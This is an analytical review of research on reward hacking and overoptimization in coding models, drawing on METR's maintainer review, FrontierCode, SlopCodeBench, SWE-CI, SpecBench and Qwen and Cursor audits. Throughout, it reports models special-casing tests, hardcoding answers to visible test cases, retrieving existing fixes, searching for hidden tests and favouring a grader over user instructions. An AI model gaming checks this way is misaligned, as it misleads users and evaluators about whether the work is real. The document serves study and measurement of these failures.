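Leaving out a separate reward model may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes fitting the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Span-KTO, the Qwen team's method for learning from users' replies, belongs to the same broad family of methods.

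### Errors that do little harm

Training on a fixed score doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. A verifier that scores every patch 20 points too high still ranks the patches correctly, and the extra points cancel out in GRPO's advantages, so training on it is harmless. The gap between its score and the true reward stays at 20 points throughout training.

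*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) nevertheless calls the rise and fall in quality inevitable in a broad class of methods that choose among a model's outputs, including best-of-n sampling. This supports the Qwen team less strongly than it seems to, because in Wahi's summary the analysis depends on stated conditions and allows four kinds of curve: quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then improve. The shape depends on which outputs the verifier misjudges.

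Code quality can rise and then fall as a reward model chooses from more attempts. Suppose half of a policy's attempts are good, and the reward model scores them above nearly all the bad ones. The exception is one attempt in 1,000, which contains a trick that produces bad code but gets the highest score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 attempts raises the chance of good code from 50% to 99%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 lowers it to 37%, because at least one of them usually contains the trick.

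Pass-or-fail tests give a different curve. Suppose 3 in 8 attempts at the leap-year bug are good, 1 in 8 special-cases the tests, and the selector picks at random among the attempts that pass. With more attempts, the chance of getting good code rises from 37.5% and levels off near 75%. The gap between the pass rate and the rate of good code grows from 12.5 to 25 percentage points, but quality never falls, because selection doesn't change the share of passing attempts that are good.

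Reinforcement learning can change that mix, because a policy rewarded for a shortcut on a hard bug may start using it on bugs it could have fixed properly. So the curve showing that the tests are safe for choosing among attempts doesn't show that they are safe for training.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) provides some direct evidence from code about which errors matter. The researchers trained models to write fast solutions to programming contest problems. Their most successful reward was 1 if a program was correct and ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions, and −1 otherwise. They had recorded the human running times in advance, but the speed of their servers drifted, so they adjusted the recorded times with a multiplier and an offset. A wrong adjustment makes every program look faster or slower relative to the human solutions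 than it really is.

To test how much this calibration mattered, Chambon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight different adjustments for each of two types of reward. The share of correct programs varied by only 1.9 percentage points with one type and 2.5 with the other, and results on the strictest measure of speed varied by about 1 to 3 points. Repeated runs of the same training differed by 1 to 2.5 points, so calibration had little or no effect. The researchers suggest that GRPO absorbs part of the error because the error affects all the attempts in a group in much the same way.

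Calibration mattered far more when they measured the finished models. They rescored the same programs with different adjustments, and the share that were correct and among the fastest tenth fell from 41.1% to 5.8% for one model, though the ranking of models stayed stable. This illustrates the difference between a level gap and a widening gap. An error can make the absolute quality score almost meaningless and still have little influence on what the model learns.

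The way the reward combined speed with correctness had a much larger effect. In one version, Chambon and colleagues averaged the two, so a wrong but fast program scored the same as a correct but slow one. With that reward, 35.8% of programs were correct, compared with 46.2% when the reward required both. When they rewarded speed alone, the model stopped producing any correct programs.

The calibration result covers one model, one task and one kind of error. It narrows the Qwen team's claim but doesn't contradict it. A fixed reward can fail through hacking only if it scores bad code above good code and the policy can find that bad code.

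Chambon and colleagues also kept their reward fixed for 10,000 updates, roughly 30 passes over the training problems, and it remained useful. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of held-out problems with a correct solution in the faster half rose from 23.4% after 1,000 updates to 39.6% at the end. This measure was close to the reward, so it would not have detected a loss in readability, for example.

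### Whether stronger policies need new verifiers

The Qwen team's claim is about how capable the model is, while most of the theory is about how far it is optimized, and the two can have different effects. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from training on a reward model than smaller ones did, but overoptimized by about the same amount. The quality of both also peaked at about the same KL divergence. If code worked the same way, developers wouldn't need a new verifier just because they had a bigger model.

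Agents that work in a repository may be different, because new skills, such as searching the internet for a fix to copy, give them new ways to earn reward. The Qwen team removed later commits from the projects' histories and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it, yet some agents still looked up existing fixes. The team argues that developers can't prevent all such behaviour by securing the environment in advance, because the behaviour depends on how the policy searches for information. This is a better argument for co-evolution than the theorem about hackable rewards, although it applies much less to a model that writes one function at a time.

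Distance from the starting model is not a reliable warning sign either. Wahi describes a production system in which revising the prompt, without retraining the model, raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed. Skalse and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A smooth curve like Gao's, fitted to the early part of such a run, could miss the collapse.

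Even if fixed rewards do fail, changing them may not work. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain hacking with their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A verifier compresses many requirements into one score, so it gives the same score to very different behaviours, such as a real repair and a special-cased one. Optimization then pushes the policy towards whichever is easiest to produce. The third part of the hypothesis is that policies and verifiers adapt to each other, as the Qwen team recommends. But Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that the two often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This seems a particular risk when closely related models write the code, judge it and repair the tests.

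The theorem about hackable rewards applies to an updated verifier as much as to the original, since a repaired test suite is still imperfect. Skalse and colleagues instead recommend restricting the possible policies or limiting how hard training optimizes the reward, and checking the resulting policy before deployment. Developers could follow that advice with a fixed verifier. The experiment by Wu and colleagues doesn't settle whether the verifier needs updating, since freezing the critic made little difference to the final policy.

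The theory gives developers good reason to expect that a policy could exploit almost any imperfect verifier, but it doesn't predict when that will happen for code or how much quality will fall. Gao's constants come from other tasks and would probably differ for every combination of policy and verifier. A developer who wants to know whether a test suite will stay reliable for another 100 updates or another 10,000 has to train against it and check the code in some other way.

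## Does a passing score mean the code is good?

The most direct way to check code that has passed its tests is to ask the people who maintain the project whether they would merge it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, did this in a March 2026 study. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Their verdicts give an estimate of the gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept.

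### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing framework pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood when the bug was reported, and hid the author's identity from the maintainers. The maintainers could accept the patch or request changes, and METR asked them to decide as they would in their normal work, with two exceptions. The project's automated checks weren't available, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because nobody had asked them to write any.

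Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that failed to check how often the tests reject good code. It found this on only 1 of 27 tasks, so it counted every failing patch as one that a maintainer would reject. But the sample was small and not random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more tests that reject correct fixes. If OpenAI is right, METR's figures somewhat overstate the gap between the test pass rate and the rate at which maintainers would accept patches.

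### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. Many of the rejected patches were probably close, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore reports every merge rate as a percentage of that 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

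The adjustment reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to about 24. METR's averages imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 34%. METR's exact figure for the adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

METR says roughly half of the passing patches are unmergeable even after the adjustment, but the averages suggest a slightly lower figure of about four in ten.

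Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad patches. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true gap is larger. But maintainers may have accepted some human patches because they recognized them as already merged. In that case, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the average gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The study gives strong evidence that a gap exists but much weaker evidence about its size.

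The gap also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest code, so it's impossible to tell whether the project's tests are unusually lenient or the reviewer was unusually strict.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. A moderate gap in success rates can become a sixfold gap in task length because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. But the exact ratio is unreliable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

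### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the bug, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. More thorough tests could catch many of the patches that don't work, but would catch few of the badly written ones.

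The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was only a little higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more were rejected only for poor code quality. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

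Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in ways that the benchmark's tests don't measure, which would be surprising if models learned only to pass tests. Anthropic may have rewarded code quality directly, or the model's code may have improved as its general ability did. The maintainers' verdicts are consistent with either explanation.

### Whether newer models have a larger gap

METR fitted a line to the scores by model release date. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. If this gap were reliable, test scores would overstate progress more with each generation of models.

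However, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 20 points a year. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing or shrinking quickly. On scikit-learn, METR estimated that merge rates rose faster than test scores. METR treats the trend as weak evidence.

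Even a firm trend would not show that the gap is widening, because the five models came from two companies and weren't checkpoints of a single training run. Such a trend would mainly help someone who wants to forecast AI progress from benchmarks.

METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors normally revise their patches after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The tasks were small (the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average), and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

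### What newer models score on mergeability

For newer models, the closest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building the benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

METR's maintainers read every patch. The FrontierCode maintainers instead wrote down what they would require, so that a program and a language model could grade any number of patches. Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are *blockers*, which a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it. The rest cover qualities that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is

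score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three fail a blocker, and the other two meet criteria worth 80% and 60% of the total weight. Its pass rate is 2 / 5 = 40%, but its score is (0.8 + 0.6) / 5 = 28%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, so a score of 28% doesn't mean that a maintainer would reject 72% of attempts.

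Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they must fail, much as the Qwen team does with its test scripts. Other rules limit which files and how many lines a patch may change, because a correct fix mixed with unrelated edits takes longer to review and may break something else. A language model judges readability and design.

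Fixed tests can reject a correct patch because it uses a different function name from the one they expect, as happened with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified. To avoid this, Cognition uses a language model to adapt the tests to each patch before running them. This should reduce the number of correct patches that fail, but the model could also adapt a test to a wrong patch and let it pass.

The blockers can catch problems that an ordinary test would miss. In one task, a maintainer asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, and wanted every warning in the program to use it. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line but sent the remaining lines straight to the standard error stream. The output is exactly the same today, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each of these warnings would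 go to the new place.

The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored 0. That is a fair judgement about maintainability, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. FrontierCode applies one author's standards consistently, which removes some of the noise in METR's study, but those standards are still personal.

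In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, so its low score on the hardest tier reflects which tasks Cognition put there as much as it reflects the model.

Scores have since risen, and in late October Cognition published a harder version of the benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The table compares scores on the new version with scores on its predecessor, FrontierCode 1.1.

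| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 suggest rapid progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page reports results for the 100 hardest tasks. If Cognition's comparison uses the same tasks, the best score rose from 34.3% in June, by Opus 4.8, to 54.6% in October. Some of the increase may come from changes between version 1.0 and version 1.1, which also began giving a score of 0 to runs that used the internet unfairly. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that code quality has stalled while test scores rise.

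The drops in the last column show how much the estimate depends on the standard. Kimi K3's score was 81% of Opus 5.5's on the old version but only 39% on the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A developer relying on the old scores would have thought the two models much closer than they are on the new version.

FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. The audits often found edge cases that the merged code missed. In one task, an agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project. Maintainers' approval is therefore only a proxy for quality, and a particularly weak one for security, where a small detail can matter a great deal. The new version includes security patches,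 but the overall score combines them with everything else, so a high score doesn't show that a model writes secure code.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent, and a benchmark on which models still struggle supports its argument that software engineering is far from solved. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI lists the scores but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition's claim that its grading has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro also rests on its own analysis. The scores may still be accurate, and other companies' models hold the top places, but METR's smaller study is more independent evidence for a level gap.

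### Code that the agent has to extend

A reviewer can only predict whether code will be easy to change. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this by having agents write a program from a short specification, then extend it to meet a series of new requirements. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent sees only the new specification and its existing code, not the tests or the earlier conversation.

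One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through its first version has to rewrite much of it later. If it keeps those rules in one place, it can add a language without changing the rest of the code.

The researchers tracked two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, CC, which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with every added branch. Each function f has a mass

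mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5, each with a mass of 25. Erosion is 200 / 300, or 0.67. If the agent adds each new feature as another branch in the large function, erosion rises. Splitting that function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would reduce erosion to zero.

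The sharp cut-off is a weakness of this measure, because one extra branch can take a function from 10 to 11 and make its entire mass count. Both measures also describe the code itself, and researchers have found such measures to be weak proxies for maintenance effort.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity rose during 75.5%. No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages that its new code might have broken, at 14.8% of stages.

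Passing the basic tests also became a worse guide to whether the program was correct. The share of programs that passed these tests, which check behaviour stated in the specification, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last. Orlanski and colleagues compared this share with the share that passed all the new tests for that stage, including hidden ones. Their ratios imply that about 40% of the programs that passed the basic tests at the first stage also passed the other new tests, compared with about 19% at the last. Messy code accumulated over earlier stages may have caused this, but the later requirements may also have been harder.

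Not all newer models got worse. The table shows each model's best run when the prompt only asked it to solve the problem. Lower erosion and verbosity are better.

| Model | Stages with all tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
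| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's models wrote progressively less eroded and less verbose code and passed more tests overall, while Anthropic's stayed about the same or got slightly worse. METR's maintainers had preferred the code quality of Anthropic's models to that of GPT-5, so the two companies' ranking reversed when later models were judged by a different measure.

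The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is rough because those projects had human developers, reviewers and users, while the agents worked alone and weren't told to keep the code tidy. When the researchers asked for good code, initial verbosity fell by up to 34.8%, but as the code grew, it still deteriorated at about the same rate. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

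METR's point about better prompting may apply to single patches, where asking for cleaner code may remove some of what reviewers dislike. But the decline over repeated changes seems harder to fix that way.

### Keeping an existing project working

Most software work starts from code that somebody else wrote. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from the histories of 68 real projects. Each task pairs an old version of a project with a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent checks which of the later version's tests the code still fails and writes up to five requirements. Another agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

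After each round, the benchmark gives the agent's code a value based on how many tests it passes compared with the old and later versions. If the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 150, code that passes 130 has a value of (130 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.6. Code that passes only 80 has broken more tests than it fixed, and its value is (80 − 100) / 100 = −0.2.

The overall score, *EvoScore*, is an average over all N rounds in which later rounds can count for more:

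EvoScore = (sum of γⁱ × aᵢ) / (sum of γⁱ)

Here aᵢ is the value after round i, and γ is at least 1. An agent that reaches 0.6 in round one and falls to 0.2 in round two scores 0.4 with γ = 1 and (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.33 with γ = 2. The idea is that badly structured code makes later changes harder, so an agent that writes it will do worse in later rounds.

Among 20 models from eight companies, each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. This is further evidence against a general stall. The higher scores don't quite establish that newer models break less existing code, because a model can also raise its score by adding more features. Chen and colleagues measured breakage separately. Most models broke a previously passing test at some point in more than 75% of tasks, while two Claude Opus models did so in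 fewer than half.

The researchers also report that breakages become more frequent as a task goes on, but this was true of only 12 of the 20 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

EvoScore depends entirely on tests, so it can miss faults that haven't yet caused a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the structure of the models' code with the human developers' code on tasks the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the humans on Pylint's checks of conventions such as line length and naming, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, which combines measures such as cyclomatic complexity. Models seem to have learned rules that are easy to check line by line better than they have learned to keep a program simple.

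The models' patches were nevertheless more concise than the human ones, which seems to conflict with the verbose code in SlopCodeBench. The tasks may explain the difference, because the agent in SWE-CI adds in small steps to a structure that people designed, while in SlopCodeBench it has to design the structure itself and then build on its own mistakes.

### Why experience in the field can't settle the cause

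Reports from everyday work are consistent with the maintainers' verdicts but harder to interpret. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Orlanski and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers routinely removed redundant methods from agents' code. Test scores leave out the time spent checking and cleaning up such code. But that time can't be traced to the reward, because it also depends on how developers word their requests, how well they know the project and whether they read the code before submitting it. Companies that make the most widely used assistants also rarely publish the rewards they use in training. Tracing a fault to the reward requires comparing models that differ only in how their developers scored them during training, as Robeyns and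 Aitchison did by training with and without a quality score.

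## How often do scores rise while quality stalls?

Developers rarely publish how code quality changes during a training run. The clearest record of a widening gap comes from a Qwen team run in which a monitor counted shortcuts in the benchmark attempts but did not affect the reward. The team tracked one model, Qwen-Turbo, on three versions of SWE-bench as it trained on tests, whereas METR's weak trend came from comparing finished models.

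Late in training, its pass rate could stay high while its clean resolved rate fell sharply, because shortcuts made up a growing share of the passes. *The Verification Horizon* gives these averages for the three benchmarks:

- The monitor flagged 37.76% of attempts.
- 28.57% of attempts passed the tests and drew a flag.
- 40.22% of attempts passed the tests without a flag.

The raw pass rate was 68.79%, and more than two in five passes involved a shortcut. On SWE-bench Verified, 41.35% of attempts passed with a flagged shortcut, more than the 36.49% that passed without one.

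The lower clean rate shows that the model had come to rely on looking fixes up. It doesn't show that the patches got worse, because a copied fix can be good code. The model could probably have learned to work out many of the fixes itself, since a second run that penalized flagged attempts ended with a much higher clean rate.

### How a rare shortcut spreads

The Qwen team also reviewed the model's attempts on its training tasks, of which 59.99% passed. Retrieving a ready-made solution was the most successful shortcut and one of the rarest. The model did this in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed. It looked for a fix outside the project in 7.03% of attempts, and 61.69% of those passed. Other suspicious behaviour was more common. The model overfitted to tests it could see in 30.00% of attempts and searched the project's history in 21.11%, but both groups passed less often than average.

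The team takes the low pass rates as a sign that securing the environments had made those shortcuts less useful. The difficulty of the bugs could also explain them. If a model turns to shortcuts when it is stuck, most shortcut attempts are on hard bugs, and they may still pass more often than honest attempts on the same bugs, even with a below-average pass rate.

GRPO scores each attempt against others at the same task. Suppose that honest attempts at a hard bug pass 20% of the time, attempts that look up the answer pass 90% of the time, and 5% of attempts are lookups. In a large group, the mean reward is 0.235 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so a lookup gets an average advantage of about +1.57 and an honest attempt gets about −0.08. Once half the attempts are lookups, a lookup averages about +0.70 and an honest attempt about −0.70.

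So training discourages honest work only slightly while the shortcut is rare, but strongly once it is common. This could be why the clean rate in the Qwen run fell late and suddenly, although the team didn't test that explanation.

Some evidence from other models suggests that reinforcement learning increases cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which this kind of training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Thaman's result more cautiously, as an association. The survey also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what OpenAI's o3 did when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model favoured the grader more strongly as its training progressed,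 but this result shows a change in its inclination and doesn't measure the quality of its code.

### More search on the same score

The gap between score and quality can also widen without any training, when an agent repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score highest. Zhao and colleagues studied this in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which they reprint as an appendix to *SpecBench*. Despite the title, only the code changed while the models stayed the same.

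The researchers gave each agent a public score to improve and kept a private score to check the result. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) each worked for 100 steps per task, with three trials.

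The public score improved without any private improvement in 73.8% of KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimizations. These averages cover five versions of the agent, four of which sometimes paused to review their own work for signs of hacking.

On KernelBench, the gap more than doubled, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper calls this figure both the rate of hacking and the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain. The second description would explain why the figure ends below 73.8%, since tasks with only a private gain would reduce the difference.

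The study calls all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad. If a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of the total. Normal variation between runs could hide that saving, and a real improvement would then count as a hack. Some of the rise in hacking between steps 10 and 100 is also unavoidable, because a task can't count as hacked until its public score has improved. The results are good evidence that further search often brought no real benefit, but weaker evidence that it made the code worse.

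### Programs whose parts work separately

*SpecBench* uses a more direct measure of quality. Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a specification, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a visible set of tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The gap is

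Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so a gap of zero is always achievable.

Over about 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none had a gap of zero.

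The largest gaps occurred on the largest programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and some hidden test sets were small. The SQL database task had only 11 hidden tests, so each was worth 9 points.

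In one run, the score rose while quality fell. An agent working on a C compiler first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognized the visible test cases and returned stored answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

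Such deliberate exploits were rare. Usually, an agent wrote features that worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in their "reward hacking gap", although they say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking. By the definition in the first section, these failures are ordinary false positives.

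Even careful development can leave a gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues used a different and much larger set of tests to evaluate a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected. Its developers' tests had contained only valid programs.

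This case also weakens the claim that a gap in *SpecBench* always measures gaming. About a fifth of the compiler task's hidden tests check for errors, while the visible ones check ordinary language features. Without exploiting anything, an agent can miss a requirement that no visible test covers.

### Whether the gap grows with more steps

Zhao and colleagues also measured the *SpecBench* gap at each step of the search. The typical gap never disappeared, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose after later steps. The worst cases often got worse. The typical gap stayed fairly flat when the search followed a single chain of versions and kept the best one so far.

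A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean worse code. A program that does nothing fails every visible and hidden test, so its gap is zero. If an agent turns it into one that passes 90% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones, the gap widens by 40 points even though the program is much better. The compiler run is different because its hidden test results fell.

Adding visible tests for combinations of features didn't reliably help. It reduced the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler, and it barely changed the gap on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent can write the missing code but has had no reason to, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

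*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the program that directs an agent's work and selected new versions by a numerical grade. They then tested selected versions on KernelBench tasks, which they had not used for selection. The original agent hacked the reward at a rate of 55%, a later version at 39%, and a still later one at 32%. The rate for an agent designed by people was 39%.

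The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline, but the result shows that selecting for a score doesn't always produce more cheating. An agent can improve its general way of working and cheat less on new tasks, even though a longer search on a single task gives it more chances to find an exploit.

### How much a score depends on counting cheats

Qwen-Turbo's average is 68.79% if evaluators count the tests it passed by cheating, and 40.22% if they don't. Neither figure is exactly what the model could have achieved honestly, because it might have solved some of the flagged tasks without cheating.

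Rerunning the test with the shortcuts blocked gives better evidence. In June 2026, Cursor had an auditing agent review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the auditor judged 63% of the successful attempts to have retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. Opus's scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, so at least some of the passes had depended on retrieval. Cursor sells a competing coding model, but other researchers can repeat this kind of comparison.

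METR had a similar problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, and METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of Sol's ability. Counting Sol's cheated passes as failures would shorten the time horizon METR estimates from those results, much as requiring maintainers' approval shortened Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The reduction would be largest if Sol cheated mainly on long tasks.

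The models in these evaluations could sometimes access an answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models still look for one when none is available. Gui ran eight models on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, with three attempts per task. The tasks came from a private collection, so none was in a public benchmark. The models had no internet access and could read the code but not change it, and the repository history contained no later commits.

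At least one model searched for the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks. Some looked for later versions of the project, and others searched the rest of the computer for copies of the code or the hidden tests. They typically began honestly and turned to these methods when they got stuck. Gui doesn't count recalling a fix from memory or routine browsing of a project's history as cheating.

Gui concludes that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible but unproven, since Gui tested only finished models and couldn't see how their developers had trained them. The test environment was also sealed, so none of the attempts could have succeeded. The results therefore show what models try to do, but not how much such attempts raise their scores.

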